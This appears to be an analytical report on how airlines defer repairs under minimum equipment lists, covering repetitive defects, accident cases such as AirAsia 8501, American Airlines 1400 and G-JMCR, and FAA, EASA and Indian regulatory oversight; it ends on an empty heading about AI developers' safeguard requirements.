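A long deferral can look the worst of these in an airline's statistics, but it protects crews the most because its operating conditions apply until the repair. Those conditions lapse once mechanics close the entry, so if the fault is still there, the aircraft flies with the same weakness and crews no longer take precautions against it.

### How a ten-day item can stay broken for a month

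For example, a pilot might log a fault on 26 January in an item in repair category C, which allows ten calendar days for repair. On the last permitted day, a mechanic resets the unit, sees it pass a test and closes the entry. The fault reappears on the next day's first flight, and the airline defers it again. The same thing happens eleven days later.

| Log entry | Fault recorded | Last day allowed | Entry closed |
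|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 January | 5 February | 5 February |
| 2 | 6 February | 16 February | 16 February |
| 3 | 17 February | 27 February | 27 February |

The fault is still not fixed after 33 days, yet the airline has met every deadline. A single deferral, even with the extension the airline can grant itself, would have ended on 15 February. By closing and reopening the entry, the airline gains another 12 days and never has to report an extension.

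In the earlier example of two identical units, the chance of losing the second one was about 1% over a ten-day deferral. Over 33 days, it is about 3.2%.

The dates alone don't prove that anyone cheated, since a mechanic who replaced a different suspect part each time and was wrong twice could have left the same three rows. An auditor would have to look at the work done before each closure. A new part and a test that reproduces the original conditions suggest a real attempt at repair, while three resets in a row suggest that someone was stalling or had run out of ideas.

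One remedy would be to link the entries, so that if the same fault returned within a set number of flights, the original deadline would apply again. In the example, the fault logged on 6 February would already be overdue, so the airline would have to repair it or use its extension and notify the FAA. But a mechanic who had made an honest repair could then face an expired deadline for a new failure, and crews might describe the fault in different words to avoid the link. The rule could allow a new deadline if the airline showed that the new fault had a different cause, but mechanics have often been unable to find the cause of a fault that returns.

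### Faults that nobody logs

A crew that finds a fault far from home has a reason not to report it. The airport may have no spare part and no mechanic who knows the aircraft. If the item isn't on the minimum equipment list, logging the fault could strand the aircraft and its passengers overnight. If the crew wait to log it until they reach the aircraft's main base, mechanics can repair the fault there while the aircraft is parked.

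Suppose an aircraft makes six flights between Friday morning and Sunday night, and a fault appears on the first. If the crew don't log it until after the last flight, the other five will have departed with the fault and without any of the conditions that would make it acceptable. The late entry also moves the deadline for a three-day item from Monday to Wednesday. If the item was never deferrable, all five flights were illegal.

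This practice is hard to measure because it leaves no entry to count. Inspectors can sometimes infer it from what they see on the aircraft. Avi-Go's *EASA Shares 2025 SAFA Ramp Inspection Data*, a trade summary of EASA's ramp inspection data, reports a recurring significant finding of defects that nobody had properly identified, assessed or monitored. Inspectors expect the technical log to have an entry for a stain, a dent or a loose panel. A missing entry may mean that nobody noticed the damage, so the finding does not show how often crews hide faults.

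An intermittent electronic fault leaves no visible mark, but many airliners store fault messages automatically and can print them after a flight. An airline could compare those messages with the log. Although the comparison would produce many false alarms, because computers also record momentary faults that the crew never see, it would give the airline evidence that does not depend on a pilot's willingness to write faults down.

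### When a repeated fault counts as repetitive

Canada's rules define a defect as recurring if it occurs three times within 15 flights on the same aircraft. US and European rules contain no fixed criterion. American airlines must run a programme to continuously analyse how well their maintenance works and correct deficiencies, but each airline decides how many repeats trigger an investigation.

The Canadian test is simple to apply, and an airline can't avoid it by choosing its own definition of a recurring fault. It works best for faults that return quickly. A fault that appears at regular intervals must return at least once every seven flights to occur three times in 15 flights. If a fault appears every three days, an aircraft that makes two flights a day meets the test, but one that makes five flights a day does not, even though both have the fault equally often in a month.

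A test based on calendar days would flag both aircraft, but it would also flag more trivial faults on busy ones. An airline that sets its own criterion can suit it to its fleet and to the importance of each system. But it can also choose a criterion that few faults will meet, and then report hardly any repetitive defects.

Any definition of a recurring fault also has to specify what counts as the same fault. Pilots describe symptoms, while mechanics record the parts they changed, so one problem can appear in the log under several names. A faulty part can also move between aircraft. If a workshop finds nothing wrong with a unit that fails intermittently, the unit may go back into the spares store and then into another aircraft. Each aircraft has the fault only once or twice, so a test that counts faults by aircraft misses it.

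This problem contributed to the easyJet electrical failure over France in 2006. Franklin (2020), in *Recurrent Defects*, an article on EASA's website for airlines and maintenance organisations, notes that there were inadequate measures for identifying generator control units repeatedly rejected for the same intermittent fault. He advises airlines to keep such parts out of the spares pool unless someone tracks their history.

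### Indonesia AirAsia 8501: 23 faults, each marked as closed

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Karimata Strait, killing all 162 people aboard. The official account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

According to DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015), the trouble began with a cracked solder joint in the electronics of the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. The limiter had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous 12 months, and Franklin adds that ten of those malfunctions were in the last 30 days.

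The airline does not seem to have used the minimum equipment list for these faults. According to Franklin, the airline always considered the defects closed, with notes such as "computer reset" and "no further action required". An airline has no reason to defer a fault it has recorded as fixed. The aircraft therefore flew without a repair deadline or any special conditions for the limiter.

The airline had a definition of a repetitive defect, and a fault that met it should have triggered further maintenance. Nobody identified any of the reported faults as meeting it, partly because the records were poor. The airline had no policy on recording how mechanics dealt with faults shown in the aircraft's own fault display or in the report printed after each flight, so the log was incomplete. The monthly reliability reports also did not match the number of faults. The New Daily's *Crew’s actions blamed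 for AirAsia crash in 2014* (2015) quotes the investigators' criticism that the maintenance records were "unable to identify repetitive defects and analyse their consequences".

A fixed number might not have helped, because a fault can return ten times in a month and still fall outside a reasonable definition of a recurring fault. Ten faults in 30 days is one every three days. Assuming the aircraft made five flights a day and the faults were evenly spaced, they would have been about 15 flights apart, and the Canadian test would not have caught them. It would have caught them if they came in clusters, as faults from a cracked joint well might.

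On the day of the accident, the aircraft took off at 5.35 a.m. The Jakarta Post (2015) lists the first limiter warning at 6.01 and others at 6.09, 6.13 and 6.15. After the fourth warning, according to The New Daily, the pilots tried to reset a computer system but also turned off the autopilot. The aircraft rolled sharply, then entered a prolonged stall from which the crew could not recover.

KNKT also examined the captain's earlier experience of the limiter problem. Its flight recorder data include a fault on 25 December in the computer that controls the limiter, followed by a reset of the computer's circuit breaker on the ground. Mechanics on the ground have time to check that the system has come back properly, but a reset in the air can remove functions the pilots are relying on. A crew that has seen a fault go away after a reset may come to regard resetting as the normal remedy, though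 this does not establish why these pilots chose it.

The limiter fault did not by itself make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the investigators listed the unresolved faults as one of several contributing factors. The crew's responses to the warnings and then to the stall contributed more directly. But better maintenance could have prevented the warnings.

If the list allowed it, a deferral might have been safer than the repeated closures. The crew would have known that the limiter was unreliable, and the airline would have had to find the cracked joint or replace the part by a set date. In a comment on Franklin's article, Cengiz Turkoglu recommends that airlines also tell crews about repetitive defects that mechanics have officially fixed, so that crews can prepare for a recurrence in flight. He writes that an international audit standard for airlines once required a process for this, but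 that its publishers later deleted the requirement.

The Jakarta Post quotes a more relaxed view, that repeated maintenance trouble is normal and acceptable as long as mechanics follow the manual when they fix it. Complicated aircraft do have recurring faults, but following the manual is too low a standard, because a mechanic can follow every step of a reset procedure and still leave a cracked joint in place.

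### American Airlines 1400: four deferrals in twelve days

In the other accident, the airline did use its minimum equipment list, repeatedly. On 28 September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 had a fire in its left engine while climbing away from St Louis. The nose landing gear failed to extend on the first approach, so the crew went around and lowered it with the emergency procedure. None of the 143 people aboard was injured, but the fire badly damaged the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *In-Flight Left Engine Fire* (2009), gives the maintenance history almost day by day.

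The fault was in the left engine's starting system. To start the engine, a valve opens and lets compressed air spin a small turbine, which turns the engine. The valve should then close and stay closed. Its mechanism depends on air that passes through a small metal filter. Investigators found that about 70% of the filter material was missing and that its loose end cap partly covered the air outlet. In its submission to the NTSB, American Airlines traced the events to the filter's deterioration.

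At first the only symptom was that the engine sometimes would not start. The log and the airline's computerised alerts give this sequence:

| Date in September 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | The first alert reported that the valve would not open. Staff cleared it after the starting system worked |
| 17 | A second alert led to a deferral. Mechanics replaced the valve but still could not get air through the filter, and they had no new filter in stock, so the deferral stayed open |
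| 18 | Mechanics could not reproduce the fault and closed the deferral |
| 19 | Mechanics changed the engine-start switch |
| 27 | A third alert reported the same problem. Mechanics fitted another valve and the airline deferred the fault again |
| 28 | The aircraft left St Louis with the deferral open, and the engine caught fire |

Mechanics replaced the valve six times in the twelve days to 27 September. The airline deferred the fault four times and cancelled three of those deferrals, generally after a new valve, a check and a successful automatic start, so the fault mostly returned after real work. The cancellation on 18 September comes closest to a repair that existed only on paper, because mechanics had been waiting for a filter the day before.

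Cancelling each deferral also ended its repair interval. If, for illustration, the valve had been a ten-day item and the airline had counted from the first report on 16 September, the interval would have run out on 26 September, two days before the fire. Nothing in the record suggests that mechanics closed the entries to gain time, but closing them had that effect.

#### Why the cause stayed hidden

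A false entry in the log made the problem harder to find. On 17 September, a mechanic recorded that he had replaced the filter. He later told investigators that he had taken it out, blown air through it and put it back, and had not corrected the log. Anyone who read the entry would have thought the filter was new and looked elsewhere for the problem. Other mechanics said they also checked filters by blowing through them.

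The airline's written instructions were little help to mechanics. The instructions required them to clean the filter at a major check every 5,000 flight hours but did not require a detailed inspection of the filter element or set a date for replacing it. The airline also had no written guidance for troubleshooting a failed start valve or its filter. Its technical specialists twice recommended checking the wiring.

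Mechanics had good reason to keep changing the valve, because similar repairs usually worked. Between 16 and 28 September, American's MD-80 fleet had 27 other reports of engine-starting problems, and the airline deferred 18 of them. None of the 27 problems returned within a few days after mechanics resolved them. That record should also have made this aircraft stand out, because it was the only one on which the usual repair kept failing.

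American had a system that should have caught this. Its computer automatically flagged repeat faults and deferrals, two specialists on each shift reviewed the alerts, and managers discussed recurring problems in a daily call. But *American Airlines Flight 1400 St. Louis, Missouri Maintenance Issues*, a presentation by the NTSB investigator Price, lists repeated failed starts, valve replacements and deferrals among the problems that the airline's surveillance programme missed. The alerts reached people who could act on them, and those people offered advice on each one, but nobody stopped the cycle and insisted on finding the cause.

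The start valve's low priority may have contributed. Neither Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer, nor American classified a valve failure as safety-related. That was reasonable for a valve that stays shut, because a running engine does not need its starter.

#### How the workaround caused the fire

The fire started because the valve opened in flight. While the valve was deferred, mechanics had to open it by hand for each engine start. American's approved procedure used a special wrench. Mechanics told investigators that this procedure could take 20 to 40 minutes, partly because the wrench was not in the standard tool kit. Instead, they usually reached through a small panel and pushed the valve's override button with a lever.

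Boeing had warned against this method in 1997, after another operator's valve opened during a climb. A lever could bend the slender pin behind the button, and the valve could then open by itself. Investigators found the pin from the St Louis aircraft bent into an S-shape. Mechanics had installed that valve only the day before. During take-off, the air reaching an open valve can be around 600°F and at more than twice the pressure used in a normal engine start, and it makes the starter spin freely at very high speed.

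The NTSB concluded that the mechanics' improper starting method led to the valve opening and the fire. The pilots then prolonged the fire by interrupting the emergency checklist to do nonessential tasks. The NTSB also named deficiencies in American's surveillance programme as a contributing factor.

The repeated deferrals mattered because each one led to more manual starts, which gave mechanics more occasions to use the lever. A single start with the approved wrench would have been harmless, but the procedure was slow, and mechanics had to repeat it with passengers aboard and a departure time to meet. American received 7,283 requests for maintenance changes in 2008 alone, but investigators found no request to change this procedure, apparently because the shortcut was so normal that nobody thought to ask.

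American afterwards changed its minimum equipment list. Before deferring the fault, mechanics now had to disconnect and cap the air line that operates the valve's mechanism so that the valve could not open by accident, a possibility the original conditions had not covered. They could still start the engine with the wrench. American also replaced the filters across its MD-80 fleet and redesigned the pin so that mechanics could not push it with a lever.

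The aircraft had six open deferrals when it left St Louis. The start valve, one of the six, was enough on its own to cause the accident, and the other five have no known connection with it. But a rule requiring an engineering review when an aircraft reached a set number of deferrals, or when the same fault returned for the second time, would have given someone outside the departure team a reason to look at this aircraft.

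### EASA takes up the problem

Noticing a pattern does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Franklin cites an American Lockheed L-1011 that lost power in all three engines in 1983 after an oil leak. Over the previous 20 months, the airline had recorded 12 incidents involving oil seals and the installation of detectors in the engines' oil systems. Every level of management knew about them, but supervisors repeatedly failed to make mechanics follow the installation procedure.

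In October 2025, EASA completed an assessment of repetitive defects, covering ten accidents and incidents and 110 reports from 2017 to 2023. It identified computer resets and poor logging among the problems, both of which had appeared in the AirAsia case. The reports average about 16 a year, a small number that probably reflects reporting habits more than how often faults return. People who record each recurrence as a separate, solved problem have no reason to report a repetitive defect.

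The assessment also proposed new actions. In December 2025, an EASA project manager emailed the agency's strategy report on "inadequate management of repetitive defects" to one of its advisory groups and asked for comments by 27 March 2026 (Cunial, 2025). EASA said it would consider the responses in future updates of its European Plan for Aviation Safety. The plan covers research and safety publicity as well as rule-making, so including the actions in it would not necessarily give airlines any new duty.

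Airlines might do better by following Franklin's earlier advice to avoid resets and part swaps that clear a fault only temporarily, and to be wary of intermittent faults that staff repeatedly sign off or defer without investigating. Turkoglu thinks that when a fault recurs in a critical system, such as flight or engine controls, maintenance and flight operations staff should assess the risk together immediately rather than wait for the airline's reliability programme to reveal a pattern. These assessments would take more engineering time, but airlines could limit them to systems in which another recurrence might leave the pilots with a serious problem.

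### Half of India's airliners

In February 2026, India's government published much larger numbers. Murlidhar Mohol, a civil aviation minister, told parliament that officials had analysed 754 aircraft from six airlines since January 2025 and found repetitive defects on 377 of them. National Herald's *Nearly 72% of Air India Group aircraft flagged for recurring defects* gives the figures by airline:

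| Airline | Aircraft analysed | Aircraft flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air India | 166 | 137 | 83% |
| Air India Express | 101 | 54 | 53% |
| Akasa Air | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| IndiGo | 405 | 148 | 37% |
| SpiceJet | 43 | 16 | 37% |
| All six airlines | 754 | 377 | 50% |

Air India and Air India Express belong to the same group, which had 191 of its 267 aircraft flagged for repetitive defects. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because subtracting the five named airlines from the totals leaves the sixth airline with eight aircraft that had repetitive defects but only seven aircraft overall. A small error would not change the broad comparison.

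In The Independent's *Seven out of 10 Air India aircraft have recurring technical defects*, an Air India official said the airline found more defects because it had checked its whole fleet "out of abundant caution". The official also said most of them were low-priority category D items, such as seats, tray tables and seat-back screens, and had nothing to do with safety. The official expected a two-year refit of the airline's smaller jets to deal with many of them.

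Both explanations are plausible, since an airline that inspects more closely will find more defects, and a tray table can break many times without endangering anyone. But the published totals do not separate cabin fittings from flight controls, so they can't confirm the official's claim. Even if most of the defects were trivial, the rest could include some that affect safety.

The length of the period may also make the proportion look more alarming than it is. An aircraft counts if it has just one repetitive defect in about 13 months, so if each aircraft had a 5% chance of developing one in any month, 49% of the fleet would count by the end. Air India's group figure would correspond to a monthly chance of about 9%. Both calculations assume that every aircraft in a fleet has the same chance, which is unlikely, since some are much older than others.

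The count gives the regulator a reason to ask why Air India's share is more than twice IndiGo's. Older cabins, more thorough checks and weaker maintenance could each explain part of the gap. The count can't be used to rank the airlines by safety, because it gives a recurring fault in a critical system the same weight as a seat that won't recline. It also doesn't distinguish a fault that mechanics tried and failed to fix from one that somebody closed to restart the deadline.

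A more useful figure would be the total number of days each item was out of order over a period such as three months, regardless of the number of log entries. This total would be an estimate, because mechanics would have to judge whether a fault had really gone away between entries. It would still show the problem in the 33-day example, where each individual deferral ended on time.

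## How regulators check deferrals and punish misuse

The FAA approves an airline's minimum equipment list and the programme for managing it, not each ordinary deferral. Its inspectors later check how the airline uses them. The FAA therefore learns of misuse only if inspectors look at the right records, someone complains or the airline reports itself.

### Permission to use a list

Paragraph D095 of an American airline's operations specifications authorises the airline to use its minimum equipment list and requires it to have a programme for managing deferred repairs.

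The programme must track dates, review delays, and name who manages deferrals and who may authorise them. It sets out their duties by job title, their training and how someone gains the authority to defer a repair. Under FAA guidance, an airline that blames a delay on a missing part should check that there is a valid back order with a firm delivery date. Without that check, a deferral could remain listed as "awaiting parts" when nobody had ordered any.

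The airline submits its draft list with an equipment list for each aircraft model, the management programme, the relevant training material and its procedures for crews to report faults. The principal operations inspector leads the review and consults colleagues who specialise in avionics and maintenance. They first check that the package is complete, then compare the list with the master list, the flight manual and the regulations. This comparison normally takes up to 90 days. For example, they check that the (M) and (O) procedures are fully developed and that the airline hasn't altered the standard preamble. The operations inspector signs the list, and if this is the airline's first list, the maintenance inspector issues D095.

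When the FAA makes a mandatory change to a master list, airlines should submit a matching revision within 90 days, or sooner if the agency has withdrawn a concession. If an airline takes no steps to do so, the inspector can start the process of removing D095. The local FAA office can also order a revision if it finds a deficiency in the airline's list.

When the master list becomes stricter, repairs that the airline has already deferred may stay open under the old conditions and deadline. For a category D item, two aircraft in the same fleet could therefore fly with the same fault on different terms for up to 120 days.

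Inspectors can also approve the wrong thing because their own instructions are wrong. The FAA's *Special Emphasis Review* (July 2011) corrected inspector guidance that conflicted with the intent of the rule on airlines' minimum equipment lists. The agency's lawyers had explained that intent in 1997. The review also told operations inspectors to check airlines' deferral procedures against the corrected guidance. An airline that had followed the old guidance may have broken the rule with its inspector's approval, and a fine for that would be hard to justify.

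### Reconstructing a deferral

No single record shows whether a deferral was proper. An auditor who wants to check one afterwards has to compare several:

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Aircraft log | What the crew reported, and the date that sets the deadline |
| Deferral record | Which entry the airline used, and when it deferred and repaired the item |
| Minimum equipment list in force at the time | Which conditions and repair category applied |
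| Maintenance work records | Whether mechanics completed the (M) procedure, what they replaced and how they tested it |
| Dispatch releases | Whether the dispatcher applied the limits to each flight |
| Lists of authorised staff and their training | Whether the person who deferred the repair had the authority |
| Back orders and extension approvals | Why the repair was late, and who allowed it |

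Comparing the records can expose misuse that no single record shows. For example, a deferral may look correct in the log while the dispatch release for the next flight omits the altitude limit that the deferral requires. The auditor also needs the version of the list that applies to the deferral, because an open deferral may still be subject to conditions that the airline has since replaced.

### American Airlines and its inspectors

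In February 2008, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, received a complaint about American Airlines. It contained ten allegations, including that the number of deferrals had risen and that the airline was abusing its list. The complainant also sent them to the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010) confirmed the increase:

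| Period | Average open deferrals per day | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 298 | 0.42 |
| January to May 2008 | 394 | 0.60 |
| November 2009 | 254 | 0.42 |

The total rose by 32% between 2004 and early 2008. The number per aircraft rose more, by about 43%, because the fleet shrank.

The inspector general pointed out that a rise in deferrals does not necessarily mean more danger. It may not mean that more equipment is breaking either, because the number of open deferrals is roughly the number of new ones each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay open. An airline with 400 open deferrals might be starting 100 a day and clearing each in four days, or starting 50 a day and clearing each in eight. In the first case, it should find out why its equipment fails so often, while in the second it may need more parts, mechanics or hangar time.

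The FAA's inspectors couldn't tell which problem American had, because they tracked the total but did not analyse the trend, the types of parts involved or the causes.

#### How the FAA handled the complaint

FAA headquarters sent the complaint to the Fort Worth office that oversaw American. In March 2008, the principal maintenance inspector told senior managers that the complainant had supplied no data to support the claim of abuse, and the office did not assess the claim. The FAA was supposed to inspect each airline's deferral policies and procedures every five years, but it completed American's inspection in May, almost seven years after the previous one.

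Inspectors from outside the office then reviewed its work over a single weekend. They read reports the office had already filed and did no checks at the airline. They also left out four of the ten allegations, including the one about the minimum equipment list. Managers in Fort Worth said they did not receive the team's report until a year later.

The inspector general also found that between 2005 and 2007, the office had skipped two years of six-monthly inspections of American's maintenance surveillance programme. This programme missed the repeated start-valve faults before the engine fire on flight 1400. The office explained that American was changing the programme in response to earlier FAA findings, but the office already knew that the programme had no procedures for finding the root causes of maintenance problems.

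In its reply to the audit, the FAA said its own oversight had already found most of the problems. A national team had evaluated American between April and September 2009 and had also noted the high number of open deferrals. By November, American was down to 0.42 open deferrals per aircraft, slightly below the industry average of about 0.5 reported by the airlines' trade association. The FAA judged American's management of deferrals satisfactory. The inspector general objected that the agency had acted only after the auditors briefed its officials that it needed to.

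The FAA and the inspector general also disagreed about flight 1400. The FAA reviewed the maintenance records itself and counted four replacements of the start valve instead of the NTSB's six, and said the third valve had worked normally for 25 flights over seven days. It argued that a surveillance programme would not usually flag such a history as a chronic problem. The inspector general still thought the programme had failed, and noted that American and the NTSB had both agreed it needed changes. Maintenance records are a weak basis for finding repetitive defects when two federal agencies can't agree on how many times a valve was replaced.

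The FAA did agree to examine more than the total. From June 2010, an analyst was to give American's inspectors a quarterly report on deferral rates, extensions, delays and cancellations to help them spot adverse trends and plan extra inspections.

A spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American's pilots, told The Dallas Morning News (2010) that the audit affirmed the union's safety concerns, but that management had addressed many of them since the department began its inspection and the FAA increased its oversight. The fall in open deferrals fits his account, although American also had its own initiatives to reduce them.

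### Fines and other remedies

An airline that reports its own violation can avoid a penalty if it develops a comprehensive solution. Between January 2007 and the end of the audit, American made at least 13 such reports about improper use of its minimum equipment list. In one case it had deferred a navigation component that wasn't on the list. Regulators have good reason to offer this leniency, because their inspectors would probably never find most of these cases themselves.

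The bargain works only if the regulator insists that the airline fix the problem. In December 2007, American reported that a technician whose qualification had expired had done required inspections on the aircraft damaged in the flight 1400 fire. The FAA asked for a comprehensive plan within 20 days. American submitted its plan nine months later, after an extension, and proposed to counsel and retrain the technician. The airline had reported two other cases of expired qualifications that year, so retraining one person was unlikely to be enough. It later introduced automatic warnings to staff whose qualifications were about to expire.

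For more serious cases, the FAA can seek a civil penalty. In August 2008, it proposed to fine American $4.1 million for improperly using its minimum equipment list to return an aircraft to service. American disputed the penalty, and the case was still open 16 months later. In February 2010, the FAA said its proposed penalties over American's maintenance totaled about $4.4 million for the previous two years, so this case presumably made up nearly all of that. A proposed penalty is only the agency's opening position, and a fine still in dispute after more than a year has little effect on the people deciding whether an aircraft can leave tonight.

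Removing D095 would have a much more immediate effect, because the airline would have to repair every listed fault before flying again. American had 394 open deferrals across roughly 660 aircraft, so hundreds of aircraft could have been grounded at once. An inspector could hardly threaten that over a few late repairs. Withdrawing the airline's right to extend its own deadlines is a more believable threat, because the airline could still defer repairs but would have to ask the FAA for each extension.

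### The same weaknesses in later audits

In October 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General published another audit of American, *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021). It cited allegations raised in Congress that mechanics had been forced to take shortcuts in repairs to keep aircraft in service. According to AP's *Watchdog Finds Flaws in FAA's American Airlines Oversight*, the auditors concluded that the FAA routinely failed to ensure that American found the causes of its maintenance problems. In some cases, the agency closed its file before the airline took any corrective steps.

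The DOT Office of Inspector General found a similar pattern in a 2025 audit of the FAA's oversight of SkyWest, a regional airline. Inspectors did not always recognise repeat violations. The FAA office had also failed for more than four years to resolve problems with SkyWest's practice of remotely returning aircraft to service after maintenance. Office leaders told inspectors to pursue compliance by a method that was not in FAA guidance, and the auditors recommended that general letters not replace the formal letters meant for violations. Turnover, poor communication and slow access to the airline's data added to the delay.

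In February 2026, the inspector general published an audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines, conducted from May 2024 to December 2025. Yamat (2026) reports that inadequate staffing, high turnover and improper virtual inspections had hindered the agency's work. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* puts the vacancy rate at 33%. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, only two inspectors oversaw United's engine operation, which handled more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026.

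Two people could not examine every engine, because seeing each one just once a year would mean looking at four apiece every working day. They have to use the airline's data to choose what to inspect, so access to that data is important. Shepardson's Reuters report lists obstacles to getting it among the audit's findings.

FAA policy requires inspectors to postpone a review that they cannot do on site. But Newsday reports that inspectors told the auditors their front-line managers had instructed them to do reviews virtually instead. A virtual review makes the schedule look complete, whereas a postponed one would remain visibly overdue. An inspector in the cockpit can check a deferral by looking for the placard and the collar on the circuit breaker, and may notice a broken item that nobody has mentioned. On a video call, the inspector mostly sees what the person holding the camera chooses to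 show.

These audits suggest that an FAA inspector may lack both the time and the data to find out how often SkyWest or United misused deferrals. The audits concern maintenance oversight in general, and their findings do not establish how often either airline did so.

### A British extension that the FAA's rules might also have allowed

A serious incident in 2018 exposed weaknesses in an airline's internal controls. A Boeing 737 freighter, registration G-JMCR, was flying at night from Amsterdam to East Midlands Airport in England. As on the easyJet A319 over France in 2006, one engine-driven generator was out of order and the auxiliary power unit's generator was replacing it. The British regulator had approved the operator's minimum equipment list, which was based on the FAA's master list because EASA had not issued one for this model.

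During the descent, the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilot's screens went blank. The captain flew the approach by hand, with warning lights flashing and false terrain warnings sounding, and landed safely. The AAIB (2019) traced the failure to the control unit for the other engine's generator. The unit had not been properly secured in its rack, and it had moved about three centimetres forward and lost contact.

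The records help explain why a healthy generator failed. Between 1 and 9 October, mechanics had swapped that control unit with one of the other two three times without any paperwork, probably to test whether the deferred generator's fault would follow the control unit to its new position. If one of those swaps left the unit loose, the search for the first fault caused the second. Because the swaps were undocumented, later mechanics also had no reason to check the rack. When the co-pilot's instruments flickered on landing at Amsterdam, an engineer reset a circuit breaker, ran the engine successfully and released the aircraft.

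#### Three chances to make the repair

The operator's manual required deferred defects to be fixed before an aircraft left a maintenance base. The airline first deferred G-JMCR's generator fault during scheduled maintenance at East Midlands, its main base, between 5 and 8 October. The aircraft returned there three more times and left each time without the repair. Mechanics at other airports began work on the fault but could not finish before the next departure.

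On 11 October, while the aircraft was in Oslo, the airline gave itself a one-time extension. Its manual allowed this only in "exceptional circumstances", when a repair had not been reasonably practical, and one of three named managers had to approve it. The airline said that extensive wiring checks and fitting new components had not revealed the cause.

That reason was true but incomplete. The manual accepted a lack of time, as well as a lack of spares or staff, as a reason a repair might be impractical. An airline that keeps an aircraft on a tight schedule will always be short of time, so under this wording its own schedule can justify the extension. The fault turned out to be a burnt pin in a connector, a known problem on which Boeing had issued advice in 2004. According to the accident summary *B734, en-route, eastern England UK, 2018*, engineers fixed both defects fairly easily after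 the incident. A longer stay in the hangar would probably have helped more than a longer deadline.

In May 2018, internal auditors questioned the competence of staff in the airline's maintenance control centre. The airline then created the post of defect controller to tighten its control of deferrals. A contractor took the job in June and left on 24 September, and the post was still vacant on the night of the incident. The fleet had grown from 11 to 17 aircraft in 18 months. The airline reviewed the previous night's events in a conference call every day except weekends and public holidays.

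The AAIB named the management of deferred defects and the recording of maintenance among the contributory factors. It made five recommendations to the operator about its safety management and one to the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. The authority gave its initial response that November in its *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2019). It marks each recommendation as open or closed in these published responses, so outsiders can at least see when it considers the matter finished.

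Under the FAA's rules, the airline would have had to report such an extension within 24 hours. That would have been too late, because the approval came on 11 October and the electrical failure at 1.55 the next morning. The earlier departures from the main base were a better opportunity to intervene, but to notice them, someone would have had to compare the deferral record with the aircraft's movements each day. That work would naturally have fallen to whoever held the vacant post.

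### India's rising enforcement figures

India's civil aviation ministry has published enforcement figures for five years. Tripathi, in *Airline technical defects hit five-year high in 2025*, reports them alongside the number of significant technical defects that scheduled airlines reported during flight operations:

| Year | Significant technical defects | Enforcement cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 514 | 1 |
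| 2022 | 528 | 7 |
| 2023 | 487 | 24 |
| 2024 | 692 | 31 |
| 2025 | 889 | 42 |

The enforcement cases cover all kinds of safety violations by airlines and maintenance companies. The ministry did not say how many involved deferrals, so the figures can't show whether airlines misused their lists more often.

The figures suggest that the regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, became more willing to act. Reported defects rose by 73% over the period, while enforcement cases rose from one in 2021 to 42. Between 2022 and 2023, defects fell slightly and enforcement cases more than tripled. A worse safety record could account for part of the increase, but one case is so few that it probably reflects weak enforcement that year more than good behaviour by airlines.

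The directorate uses audits, night surveillance, ramp inspections and spot checks. It publishes its surveillance plan each year, so the public can see what it intends to inspect, but airlines can also use the plan to prepare. Spot checks partly offset this. The ministry says inspectors verify an airline's corrective action at the next audit or surveillance visit. For a deferral that should last three or ten days, a check at the next audit can confirm that the procedure has changed, but it comes too late to protect flights already made with the fault.

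### Why misuse persists

Pressure to keep the schedule is the most obvious explanation, and G-JMCR shows how it can influence decisions without anyone giving an improper order. Each time the aircraft reached a base, someone had to choose between a certain delay and a deferral that had so far caused no trouble. Pilots away from base face a similar choice about whether to record a fault. In Flight Safety Australia's *Do it now or pay dearly later*, Gus Anderson, an airworthiness engineer at Australia's aviation regulator, says investigations often reveal that pilots have flown with unrecorded defects while away from their main base. The regulator had a reason to investigate these cases, so the practice may be less common among pilots in general.

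Parts shortages matter too, but an airline has some control over them. The complaint against American alleged that the airline had cut its stock of spares, although the inspector general did not list this among the allegations it confirmed. An airline has little choice but to wait when a manufacturer cannot supply a part, but one that decides to stock fewer parts saves money and relies on deferrals when it runs short. Both airlines would pass the FAA's back-order check, which covers only whether the part is on its way.

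Airlines can fairly reply that a high number of deferrals isn't proof of abuse. American could also point to its voluntary reports and the nine auditors it added to its surveillance programme. United said in response to the 2026 audit that it had long supported giving the FAA the resources it needs. Airlines can benefit from a well-staffed regulator, since a thinly staffed one may take longer to approve their revisions and extensions.

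Unions know first-hand what happens on the aircraft, but they also bargain with the airlines they criticise. While American's pilots were pressing their concerns, the union for the airline's mechanics and ground workers, which had jobs at stake, was campaigning against foreign repair stations as a safety and even a terrorism risk. The FAA and the airlines that used those stations said they were safe. An auditor should therefore treat a union's complaint as a reason to check the records. The Fort Worth office instead dismissed the claim of abuse for lack of data, although the data were in the airline's records and the FAA's own files, and the complainant may have had no access to either.

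Inspectors who had grown too close to the airline may be partly to blame for that failure. The audits provide some support for this, particularly in the SkyWest office's reluctance to use formal letters. The Fort Worth office also had another reason to be reluctant. If American had been abusing its list, the office had missed it, so investigating the complaint meant investigating the inspectors' own work as well as the airline's, which even a conscientious inspector is badly placed to do. The outside team should have solved this problem, but it relied on the same office's reports.

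The FAA accepted the recommendation that such teams verify the facts at the airline and share their results with the local office. Staff shortages make that harder, because experienced inspectors who investigate another office's airline leave their own with less supervision. Rotating inspectors would make them less close to the airlines they oversee, but the FAA would also lose some of the knowledge that it was already losing through turnover at SkyWest and United.

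## Existing exceptions to AI developers' safeguard requirements

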